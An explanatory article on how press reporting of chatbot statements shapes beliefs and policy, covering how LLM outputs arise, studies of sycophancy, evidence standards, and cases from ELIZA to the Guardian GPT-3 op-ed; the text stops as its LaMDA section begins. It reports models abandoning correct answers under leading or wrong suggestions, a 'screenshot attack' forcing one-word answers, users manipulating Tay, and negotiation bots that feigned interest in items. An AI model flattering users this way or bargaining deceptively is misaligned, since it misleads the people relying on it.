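# How press coverage of chatbot statements shapes public and policy beliefs about AI

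## What a chatbot's statement is and what it can show

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a user types. News organizations often report its replies the way they report a person's words, with headlines stating that it "said", "admitted" or "apologized". The habit is decades older than today's systems, but it spread widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Critics hold that it gives readers false ideas about how artificial intelligence (AI) works and who is responsible for it, and that officials may act on those ideas. In January 2026, for example, major outlets reported an apology from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for sexualized images of children. The journalist James Ball recounts in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (2026) that xAI had issued no such statement and that a user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt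 apology".

A news report that quotes a chatbot can inform or mislead, depending on what the quoted text is evidence of. That depends first on how the chatbot came to produce the text.

### How an output arises

Current chatbots run on large language models. A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply, called the output, is complete.

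The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalizing the rest. Much of a chatbot's courteous manner comes from this second stage. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact similarly explains in *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) that engineers add refusals to help with crime, and the neutral, helpful tone of most assistants, on top of next-word prediction.

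Before a chatbot's model receives a user's question, it receives the company's standing instructions, called the system prompt. Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that this text gives its chatbot Claude current information and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. In instructions from mid-2025 that The Decoder reproduced, xAI told Grok that its replies "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if good evidence supports them. A reader who sees only the reply cannot tell which of its features come from such instructions.

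A chatbot's statement sometimes repeats text that the company wrote. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison examined a system prompt that contained a model answer for a parent who wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In that answer, the chatbot declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, he got the model answer back almost word for word, including the axolotl.

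Outsiders can rarely inspect the whole input. Anthropic publishes one version of its core system prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, but does not publish others. The input also includes the user's prompt, the conversation so far and, in some products, search results or notes saved from earlier sessions. Under the instructions Willison examined, if Claude declines a request for song lyrics, it must also decline reworded versions for the rest of that conversation. The same question can therefore get different replies in a new chat and an existing one, and a screenshot of the last exchange would not show why.

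The final step is partly random. For each candidate token i the network computes a score, z_i, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The program then draws a token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. The operator chooses the "temperature", T. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being drawn at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. At T = 0, by convention, the program always takes the top-scoring token, so in principle the same input should always give the same output.

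Even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable, the same prompt often produces different texts. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one openly available model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size varies with traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which causes tiny rounding differences that occasionally change which token the model chooses. When the researchers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. Commercial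 chatbots generally run without that fix, and users cannot see the server's traffic.

### One question, several answers

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech asked 106 models about 20 decisions, some trivial and some about jobs or housing. One question, about naming a cat, was "Is Luna the better choice?" He varied the wording, allowed only "Yes" or "No" as a reply, and asked about both options in turn, so that a model with a fixed preference would answer "Yes" half the time. The table shows the average share of "Yes" replies across all 20 decisions.

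| Wording | Neutral question | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

The facts about the cat are the same in every condition, but the models' answers change with the wording of the question. A hesitant "maybe?" drew more agreement than a confident "right?" in nearly every model. Part of that gap may come from ambiguity, since a model could take the "maybe?" version as asking only whether Luna is possibly the better name. Stating a preference first, as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", raised agreement by an average of 24 points over the neutral question, and did so in 105 of the 106 models. Readers can't correct for leading questions with a fixed discount, because the effect differs between models. On the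 first wording, older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?", while newer ones agreed less.

A wrong suggestion in the prompt can make a language model less accurate even on factual questions. Jean Seo, Pepa Atanasova and Isabelle Augenstein tested this in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) with 14 models and about 42,000 short questions, each with a single verifiable answer. All 14 models did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. Accuracy fell from roughly 57% without a hint to 28% when the prompt presented a wrong answer as a shared view ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"). Crediting the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points, while whether the user claimed expertise made almost no difference. The models were all open-weight, some of them very small, and the larger ones were swayed less often,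 so the figures do not apply directly to the flagship chatbots that journalists usually quote.

Assigning a chatbot a role also changes its answers. In *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), Stefanie Kunkel, Tilman Hartwig and colleagues gave models the questions from a long-running German survey of environmental attitudes, which is scored from 0 to 10. They then told three of the models to answer in various roles. Answering as an economic liberal tended to lower the scores, while answering as an employee of an environmental organization raised them in all three models. Across six professional roles, the average shift from the model's default position was 2.0 points for Grok 4.1, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.3 for GPT-5.2. When the prompts gave the same roles to the user instead, with "I am a CFO" replacing "You are a CFO", for example, the average shifts were 1.6, 1.9 and 0.7 points, respectively.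 Similarly, Grok wrote its apology for one user and "a defiant non-apology" for another who asked for one, as Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) records.

Willison describes a popular "screenshot attack", in which someone who wants a striking quotation forces a chatbot to answer yes or no to a controversial question and circulates the result. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), he points to an instruction Anthropic wrote to counter this, which says Claude may decline to give a one-word answer on contested issues or figures and explain why. So a headline about what Claude "thinks" of a politician may depend on whether the reporter asked before or after Anthropic edited the system prompt.

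### What attribution promises

Attribution tells readers who is responsible for a statement. The code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists in the United States asks reporters to identify sources clearly, so that the public can "judge the reliability and motivations of sources". The news agency Reuters says in its *Standards & Values* that its reputation for accuracy depends on the credibility of its sources. The Associated Press accepts anonymous material only from a source who is reliable "and in a position to have accurate information". A reader who sees "she said" may therefore assume that the source is a person who was able to know the matter, whom a reporter can question again, and who could damage her reputation, lose her job or face legal liability for what she said.

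A chatbot only occasionally has access to the facts it is asked about. If it has just retrieved a public document, the relevant text is in its input and it may summarize that text well. When it is asked about a company's unannounced plans or the cause of last night's fault, its input usually contains no relevant information, but the model will often produce a fluent answer anyway.

A follow-up question adds text to the conversation, and the model generates a new output from the longer input, without anyone going back to memory or files. Earlier research that Seo and colleagues review found that asking "Are you sure?" can be enough to make a model drop a correct answer. A reporter learns something about a human witness's first statement when the witness retracts it, but a chatbot may reverse its answer only because of the follow-up question.

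Nobody at the company chose or approved the words in a chatbot's statement. People do write and approve a company's own statements, such as xAI's July 2025 apology for Grok's conduct, and they can face consequences for them. A company is still responsible for what its chatbot does to users and third parties, whether or not it endorses a particular sentence the chatbot generates.

The case for careful attribution does not depend on whether language models think or understand, because even a person, who does both, is a poor source on a board meeting she did not attend. Techdirt and Full Fact both flatly deny that language models think or understand, but the question remains in dispute.

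### Four uses of an output as evidence

In a lawsuit from early 2026, lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage accused Google of infringing copyright when it trained its Gemini models on books. By Ball's account, the complaint describes how Gemini produced detailed information and quotations from N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*, and then "confirmed" that the material "comes directly from my internal training data". That exchange could serve as evidence of a fact about the world, of how the model behaves, of how the model works inside, or of what material the company holds, and each use needs a different check.

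When a chatbot makes a factual claim about something like the plot of a novel, a reporter can check it by opening the book. Models still generate false statements, which engineers call hallucinations, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they can give inconsistent outputs to identical inputs. An output is therefore a lead to follow up. Once a reporter has confirmed the point in a document or with a person, that document or person is the source, and there is little reason to quote the chatbot.

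An output is direct evidence of the model's behavior. If Gemini generated long passages of the novel, then it can generate them, whatever the explanation. The output doesn't show how often it does so or under which prompts. An audit can measure this by putting fixed questions to the system many times and recording how often each answer appears. A usable audit reports the exact prompts, the product and version, the date, the number of runs and all the results, including the unremarkable ones. Parikh's table suggests that an audit should also use several wordings of each question, because a rate measured with one wording may not hold for another.

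Gemini's "confirmation" belongs to a third category, the self-report, in which a model describes its own workings, motives, training or past actions. Intuition misleads most here because a person can generally say whether she has read a book, whereas a model keeps only its weights after training and cannot consult the texts. Ball concludes that Gemini had no way of knowing whether the novel was among those texts, but adds that researchers increasingly question the standard account of training on which that conclusion rests. Research gives self-reports limited support at best. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence that models have privileged access to their own states, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that recent positive conclusions go beyond that evidence. Self-reports have to be checked against evidence from outside the conversation, such as training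 records, system logs, or experiments that alter a model's internals and observe whether its self-reports change accordingly.

Text in the model's current input is a partial exception, because the model can copy it. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude no longer mentioned a tool for ending conversations. When Willison asked Claude about the tool, the output attributed the rules for it to additional, unpublished blocks of instructions. That is plausible, and Anthropic acknowledges that it does not publish every version of the prompt, but only Anthropic could confirm that the output described the blocks accurately.

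The fourth use treats the output as the company's position, as in "Google admits that it trained on the novel." The text in the chat window is close to worthless as evidence of that position, which should be checked against a statement from a named person at the company, a published policy, a court filing or an internal document. The plaintiffs' lawyers seem to know the difference. Jay Edelson, whose firm acts in the case, told Ball that its confidence rested on "the word-for-word reproduction of passages", which is evidence of the model's behavior. Ball suggests that the quoted confession may have a tactical purpose, because Google may have to open its records on Gemini's training data if it wants to argue that Gemini cannot know what was in it.

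### The arithmetic of selection

Because outputs vary, anyone who tries often enough can obtain a rare one. If an answer comes in a share p of runs, the probability that it appears at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A reporter who tries a prompt 20 times and prints the strangest reply has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of seeing an answer that appears in only 5% of runs. The chance rises as more people try the same prompt. In the Feynman test, the rarer birthplace appeared in 0.8% of runs, but if 100 people each sent the same request, the chance that at least one of them would see it is about 55%. For an answer that appears once in 200 runs, the chance with 1,000 users is about 99%. Unusual replies are then overrepresented on social media because few people post ordinary ones.

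How much a single striking answer can prove also depends on how many times the reporter asked. Suppose she asked once, having decided beforehand to publish any answer, and got the striking one. A true rate below 5% would then be hard to believe, because such a rare answer would appear on a single try less than 5% of the time. If she instead asked 20 times and got it once, the same standard would rule out only rates below about 0.26%. The printed quotation would look the same in both cases, so readers need the number of tries to judge whether the system often gives that answer or the reporter got a fluke.

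Failing to reproduce a reported answer can also mislead, because it doesn't show that the report was false. If a chatbot gives the answer with probability p on each run, the chance of not seeing it in 20 runs is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. A company or skeptic who runs the prompt 20 times without seeing the answer therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that about one user in seven would get it. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 299 runs without the answer.

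All these figures assume independent tries with the same input on an unchanged system, conditions that real disputes seldom meet. The company may have edited the system prompt in response to the story, and the quoted line may have followed a long conversation. People who hunt for a quotation also vary their wording, so they are selecting among prompts as well as runs, and no formula can recover the true rate from the one screenshot they keep.

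### From coverage to belief and policy

Communication researchers distinguish two ways that coverage can influence readers. Framing is the choice of which aspects of an event to emphasize, and in what words, so as to suggest a particular cause, culprit or remedy. Agenda-setting occurs when the amount of coverage affects which issues people consider important, whatever their opinions about them. A headline that a chatbot "admitted" a safety failure frames the failure as the chatbot's own act. A month of such headlines may lead a legislature to take up AI safety even if every member distrusts the quotations.

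Anthropomorphic language gives a machine human traits or abilities, including through speech verbs such as "said" and "apologized" and mental verbs such as "knows" and "wants". Agentive framing presents the AI as the doer of an action, in place of the people who built or used it. In *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026), the writer Parker Molloy argues that such wording is "a gift to tech companies", because the chatbot takes the blame and executives escape questions. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, takes a milder view. She told Ball that human metaphors for cars and ships are normal, and that the trouble starts when the thing described comes too close to being human. She searches her drafts for "AI" to catch sentences that treat it as an actor. Only experiments and surveys can settle how far these verbs lead readers to the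 wrong conclusion.

Effects on policy are harder to establish than effects on readers. The evidence is strongest where an official text, such as a statute, a regulator's decision or a court ruling, cites the chatbot's output, because the text documents the link and its date. Evidence is weaker when an official cites the output in a debate, a hearing or an interview. This shows that the official knew of the output and found it useful, but the vote or decision might have been the same without it. The weakest evidence is that officials acted after the coverage, since the product's conduct may have prompted both the headlines and the action, or the action may have been in preparation for months. Drafts that predate the coverage would count against an effect, and internal correspondence that mentions the quotation would count for one.

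Even a citation in a formal document does not show how much the document relies on the chatbot's output. The complaint against Google quotes Gemini's "confirmation", yet the firm behind the complaint maintains that the case does not depend on the quote. Private lawyers wrote that complaint, so it falls outside the three grades, but a regulator could likewise quote a chatbot as illustration in a decision that rests on other grounds. What the official takes the output to prove also matters. A minister can reasonably cite 500 audited replies as evidence of how a product treats voters, but citing a single reply as the manufacturer's admission mistakes a generated sentence for a company statement.

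## Talking machines in the news before large language models, 1966 to 2018

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966. It ran on a small set of hand-written rules, yet scientists and journalists soon presented it as a machine that understood language. The talking machines that made news over the next half century worked in very different ways. In several cases, a person had written some or all of the words that reporters attributed to the machine.

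### ELIZA's rules and its reception

ELIZA searched each sentence a user typed for keywords. Each keyword came with templates for splitting the sentence and rules for assembling a reply (Weizenbaum, 1966). For example, the template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then inserts the third piece, whatever it means, into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you".

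If a sentence contained several keywords, the program used the one with the highest rank. "I know everybody laughed at me" could therefore trigger the rule for "everybody", and the program would print a question about who in particular the user had in mind. When the program found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

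Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user types "He says I'm depressed much of the time" and the program answers that it is sorry to hear the user is depressed. Weizenbaum had written that reply in advance for anyone who typed "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", and the program added the user's word at the end.

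Some of Weizenbaum's subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He warned that people increasingly made important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever had to interpret "What the machine says" was in much the same position as ELIZA's users. He proposed but never ran experiments on what people come to believe about a machine after talking with it, including people who know it is a machine. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that such research was the program's real purpose, and points to Weizenbaum's outline for an unpublished paper on understanding and misunderstanding.

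According to *If software is narrative* (Natale, 2018), newspapers and magazines often left out Weizenbaum's view that ELIZA worked by illusion and presented its success as support for the idea of "thinking machines". Weizenbaum responded by redesigning the program to reveal its misunderstandings. In a 1976 letter to The New York Times about another article, he wrote that science writers bear a "very special responsibility" because lay readers have to take them literally. He reasoned that if the public misunderstands computers, public decisions about them will probably go wrong too.

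This is the earliest form of the causal chain from coverage to policy, but there is little evidence for it. Natale names one press report from the 1960s and relies largely on Weizenbaum's own writings, which are better evidence of his fears than of readers' beliefs. In the most famous anecdote, Weizenbaum's secretary knew how the program worked but still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Commentators usually retell this as a case of deception, though the sociologist Sherry Turkle suggests that users may keep up the illusion because they want to. Few people could compare either account with the original program before 2021, when Jeff Shrager and the archivist Myles Crowley found its code among Weizenbaum's papers, as *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) recounts.

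### Tay and its users' words

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter. The company shut it down within days, after it had posted racist messages, some of them dictated by users. eWEEK's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes an account that began by parroting what people sent it and ended up generating offensive posts of its own. A parroted post is evidence of what a user typed and of Microsoft's failure to block it, but not of what the model produced by itself. Readers can't tell the two kinds apart from a screenshot of the post alone, so they can't use the screenshots that circulated to work out how much of Tay's speech came from its users. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, signed Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). In a passage that Durusau (2016) quotes in *"Not Understanding"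 was Tay's Vulnerability?*, Lee blamed a "coordinated attack" but took "full responsibility" for not foreseeing it.

### Facebook's negotiation bots

In the summer of 2017, news outlets around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots that had invented a secret language. The bargaining experiment behind the story, described in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), collected 5,808 negotiations in which two paid online workers had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each worker saw a private list of what the items were worth, with the whole collection worth 10 points. If the two sides recorded conflicting deals, both got zero.

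The researchers first trained a network to imitate these dialogues. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They then let the network bargain with a second copy and applied reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to high rewards more likely. Put simply, the training weighted each word the learning agent had produced by

γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score in that negotiation and μ is its average score so far, so words from a better-than-average deal became more probable. T is the length of the dialogue and t is the word's position in it. The discount γ, set at 0.95, gave later words more weight. The expression has no term for whether the words are good English.

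When the researchers updated both copies this way, the wording drifted away from human language. An odd phrase doesn't lower an agent's score if its partner is also changing and learns to respond to it. They therefore froze one copy at the imitation stage and trained the other on human dialogues again after every four reinforcement updates. With these fixes and a planning step that simulated how a conversation might continue, their strongest agent averaged 8.3 points to the imitation model's 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.6 to their 4.2, though it reached agreement in only 57% of those negotiations.

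Lewis and colleagues mention the drift only briefly, as a reason for a training choice. In June, The Atlantic reported that the bots had begun "communicating in a non-human language", a passage quoted in Poetry Foundation's *'balls have zero to me to me...'* (2017). Alarmed coverage came about six weeks later. The Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and Australia's Seven News called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) includes a viral headline claiming that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug.

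The two networks did produce repetitive strings of ordinary English words, such as "balls have zero to me to me", and may well have exchanged some information that way. The panic and emergency shutdown have no basis in the paper. The researchers changed the training procedure and carried on. When the story broke, one of them, Dhruv Batra, explained that the team had not shut the bots down but had reprogrammed them to use English, according to *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (Sneha, 2017).

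Even accounts that corrected the story repeated parts of it. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson said that inventing a language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". But the article still has "Shutdown" in its title, and it states that the bots earned points for efficiency, when in the paper they earned points for the value of the deal. Natale cites the case as an example of press sensationalism but also writes that Facebook "had shut off the project". The Independent later toned down its version, as Towards Data Science notes in *The truth behind Facebook AI inventing a new language*.

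Journalists weren't the only ones to use mental verbs. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive". They had observed a model that showed interest in an item worth nothing to it and later gave the item up as a concession. A reporter could have described this behavior without saying anything about the program's intentions.

### Sophia's script and Sophia's passport

Sophia is a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, and reporters often interviewed it as they would a celebrity. The company discloses on its website that the robot's words are "sometimes autonomously generated, sometimes scripted by a team of Hanson Robotics writers". The disclosure is written in the first person, as if Sophia were making it. On another page, the company describes Sophia's prepared speeches as a mix of scripted dialogue and AI moderated by a technician. A reporter who wanted to know whether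 a writer or the software had produced a particular sentence therefore had to ask the company.

Sophia's most notorious line came in a CNBC interview, which Digital Trends reported under the title *'I will destroy all humans,' Audrey Hepburn-inspired robot tells its creator*. The creator, David Hanson, had asked, "Do you want to destroy all humans?" The robot replied "Ok" and repeated his words as a statement. Digital Trends conceded that Hanson had "to some extent provoked" the threat. The exchange shows at most that the system could turn a leading question into agreement, which ELIZA's templates could also do.

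Sophia did worse in less prepared conversations. When a journalist writing for the World Economic Forum (2017) asked how it learned things, the robot responded with a question about the "Bitcoin bubble". Ben Goertzel, Hanson's chief scientist and Sophia's handler that day, agreed that it did not seem to know. That same month, he acknowledged in The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017) that Sophia might be better described as a work of art.

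By then Saudi Arabia had made the robot Sophia a citizen on stage at the Future Investment Initiative, a business conference in Riyadh, as Korosec (2017) reported in *Saudi Arabia’s Newest Citizen Is a Robot*. The British Council dates the announcement to 25 October and calls it "a careful piece of marketing" for the country's image as a technological innovator. When The National later asked Sophia about the decision, it printed the answer "I was surprised" as it would a person's. Readers can't tell whether software or a staff writer produced it.

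Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot is poor evidence that coverage of talking machines misleads officials. If the British Council is right, the Saudi government did it to get headlines.

### Electronic persons and the order of events

The European Union offers a more serious test because it had already debated a legal status for robots. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most advanced autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. The status might cover cases "where robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise interact with third parties independently" (quoted in RENFORCE Blog, 2018). In a call for signatures that appears in SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University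 of Artois, described the status as a possible remedy for a civil liability problem. Such a law would have given agentive framing legal force by making the machine itself answerable for the harm.

Nevejans wrote an open letter against the idea. According to TechSPARK (2018), the letter was dated 5 April 2018 and had 156 signatories, who considered the new status unnecessary and asked for an "actionable framework" instead. Euronews (2018) reports that they called the status "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They agreed that robots need safety laws, but disputed the premise that nobody could prove liability when a self-learning machine does damage. In the passage that Gizmodo Australia reproduces, they said this premise came from overestimating what robots can do, a superficial understanding of self-learning, and a picture of robots distorted by science fiction and "a few recent sensational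 press announcements".

This is an early and explicit claim, by people who knew the technology, that coverage of machines had misled lawmakers. But they opposed the proposal and were explaining why its supporters were wrong, and they named no article or broadcast that a historian could trace. "Press announcements" might also mean company publicity as well as journalism.

The panic about Facebook's bots came five months after the Parliament's vote and Sophia's citizenship eight months after it, so neither can have caused the resolution. Both could have been on the signatories' minds when they wrote "recent" in April 2018. Tay's posts preceded the vote, but the order of events alone is the weakest grade of evidence for an effect on policy. The influence of fiction is easier to document, because the resolution's opening recital mentions Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague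 and Karel Čapek's robot.

### Pepper before the Education Committee

On 16 October 2018 a robot appeared as a witness before the British House of Commons Education Committee, which was studying automation and skills. Parliament's official transcript lists "Pepper the robot" first among the witnesses on the second panel. Asked about the role of humans, Pepper answered that robots would matter but that "we will always need the soft skills that are unique to humans".

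Researchers at Middlesex University, some of whom sat on the same panel, had written the robot's answers. A parliamentary press officer confirmed this in advance to The Verge (2018) and promised that it would "be clear on the day" that the responses were not spontaneous. In the introduction, the chair thanked the university's staff and students but did not mention that they had written the replies. The reassuring line about human skills came from an institution with an interest in the subject. Morgan (2018) reports in *Middlesex robot ‘gives evidence’ to MPs* that Martin Loomes, a senior Middlesex professor who also testified, said the university had been among the first to invest heavily in such robots. If Loomes had delivered the line himself, the committee could have asked him what evidence supported it.

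News organizations handled the attribution differently. The South China Morning Post quoted the line with a plain "the robot said". BBC News put "talks" in quotation marks in *Robot 'talks' to MPs about future of AI in the classroom* and reported that the questions and answers were "pre-arranged". It also quoted Michael Wooldridge, head of AI at Oxford University, who called the event an "embarrassing gimmick". ITPro's *MPs called 'dumb' for asking a robot to testify* reported that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, had already dismissed it as a puppet show.

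The BBC misattributed one human quotation, crediting the Conservative MP Lucy Allan with the joke that Pepper was better than some ministers. The transcript attributes it to Lucy Powell, a Labour MP. Anyone can correct this mistake by checking the transcript, which names the person who made each human remark. But it lists Pepper's answers only under Pepper's name and doesn't identify the researchers who wrote them.

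## Machine-written opinion pieces and a claim of sentience, 2019 to 2022

By 2019 software could generate the kind of paragraph that Pepper's handlers had to write in advance. Three widely read texts of the next few years came largely from language models: an interview in The Economist, an opinion piece in The Guardian and a conversation that a Google engineer published as evidence of sentience. People still wrote the prompts and selected and arranged the outputs, and readers learned about only part of this work.

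### The Economist's best of five

In late 2019 The Economist's *The World in 2020* published an interview with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on text from the internet. The journalist Tom Standage asked it about the coming year, and the introduction described its answers as "(unedited)". The interview ended with a link to a blog post about the method. According to the post, which is quoted in Mind Matters News' *Did the Economist Really "Interview" an AI?* (2020), Standage obtained five responses to each question and printed "the most coherent, interesting or amusing" one. He also found that questions alone did not produce very relevant answers, which suggests that the prompts included more than the printed questions.

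Standage defended the word "unedited" on the grounds that he had not changed the wording of the answers he chose. That is true, but a reader would also take the word to mean that these were the answers GPT-2 gave when asked. If only a third of its answers had been coherent, someone choosing from five answers to each question would still have found a coherent one for about 87% of the questions.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, objected that the coherence came from the reporter. His essay in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, gives examples from his own trials of GPT-2. The model continued "I grew up in Cleveland. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and when a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, it gave the total as five. Marcus picked these examples too, so they are no more representative than Standage's.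 His pilot benchmark is more informative because it counts both successes and failures, and GPT-2 got about 21% of it right.

Marcus also found that the answers varied wildly from one trial to the next. On a question such as whether Donald Trump would win re-election, Standage's choice among five responses may therefore have determined "GPT-2's prediction". He wrote in his blog post that the model was no better at forecasting than a Magic 8-Ball. The magazine's podcast, The Economist's *The world ahead* (2019), nevertheless advertised an interview with GPT-2 about "its views". *AI vs human predictions*, a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Financial Express, used the answers to compare machine with human forecasting.

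Some experts were also impressed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson tweeted that the answers were "more coherent than those of many humans", then issued a correction. Marcus reports in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* (The Gradient) that retweets of the original outnumbered those of the correction by about 75 to 1. He concludes that the interview led the public to think conversational AI was much closer than it was, but retweet counts don't measure what people believed. Brynjolfsson himself later told Marcus that he did not consider GPT-2 anything close to human-level general intelligence.

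### Eight essays spliced into one

On 8 September 2020 The Guardian ran an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, generated the text. Amana Fontanella-Khan, opinion editor of the paper's US edition, commissioned it with help from Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley (Tobitt, 2020, *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece*). Porr had earlier used GPT-3 to write a fake blog post that became the most-read item on the website Hacker News.

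The prompt asked for an op-ed of about 500 words on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI" and supplied an introduction. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) reports that the introduction included "I am not a human. I am Artificial Intelligence". By Tobitt's account, it also included "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." So people had chosen the article's thesis and written some of its most quotable lines before the model generated anything.

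Porr ran the prompt eight times, and Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found "most thought-provoking". The published article had a little over 1,100 words. TechTalks' *The Guardian's GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI* (2020) estimates that the editors chose from about 4,000 words, assuming all eight essays had the requested length. In a note below the article, The Guardian gave the prompt, said there were eight outputs, and explained that it had cut lines and paragraphs and rearranged some of them. It did not mark where it had joined text from different essays, and The Guardian had not published the original essays in full when The Next Web wrote about the piece that day.

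Other publications then attributed the human-written lines to the machine. Junkee's *'The Guardian' Published An Op-Ed By An AI* called the piece "written entirely by an AI" and presented "I am here to convince you not to worry", a line from the prompt, as GPT-3's argument. A year later, in California Magazine, Laura Smith credited the same line to "the robotic author". *Robot wrote me, says Guardian's AI article peacefully* (2020), in the trade publication GXpress, mentioned the cutting and rearranging but wrongly described GPT-3 as The Guardian's own "new language generator".

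The splicing also makes the article hard to use as evidence of what GPT-3 could do. One passage reads "I know that I will not be able to avoid destroying humankind", which contradicts the promise in the introduction. GPT-3 may have contradicted itself within one essay, or the editors may have taken the line from the only one of the eight essays that departed from the assigned thesis. Readers cannot tell which, so they cannot judge whether the model could sustain an argument for a page, which was the most impressive thing the article seemed to show.

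In Mind Matters News' *Did GPT-3 Really Write That Guardian Essay Without Human Help?* (2020), the engineer Eric Holloway used statistics to look for places where editors had joined separate GPT-3 outputs. He slid a pair of windows along the essay and compared their letter frequencies. The difference jumped at two points, and Holloway inferred that the editors had joined outputs there. But both points coincide with changes of topic, which can also occur within a single essay. Holloway tried the method on only one other text, his own article, where long quotations caused the jumps. Nobody could check his result without the original essays.

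Martin Robbins, a science writer, compared the exercise to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming that the spammers had written *Hamlet*. Daniel Leufer, then a fellow at Mozilla, wanted to see the eight essays. So did the linguist Thomas Gloning, who asked for them in *A Robot Wrote This Entire Article*, a post to a scholars' mailing list. Charlie Beckett, who leads a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, called the result "a reasonable piece of journalism" but found it odd that readers learned only at the end that people had written the prompts and edited the text.

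Fontanella-Khan defended the choice to Tobitt. She argued that one essay would have hidden the range of styles, that eight would have been too much, and that the paper edits human contributors in the same way. She considered the piece representative of "what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be". That is a fair description of a showcase. The comparison with human contributors is weaker, because people read a columnist for the argument, which a good editor improves, whereas the headline invited them to marvel at what a program could write, and the editing altered the evidence of that. The Guardian could have shown the range of styles and preserved the evidence by running the spliced version with links to all eight essays.

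Readers shared the article more than 46,000 times within three days and more than 58,000 times within a week, but nobody counted how many of them read as far as the note at the bottom.

### Nine conversations in one interview

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was Google's research system for generating chatbots. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the company's Responsible AI group, was assigned to test it for prejudice, for example against certain religions, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). He came to believe that it was sentient, or able to feel and have experiences.

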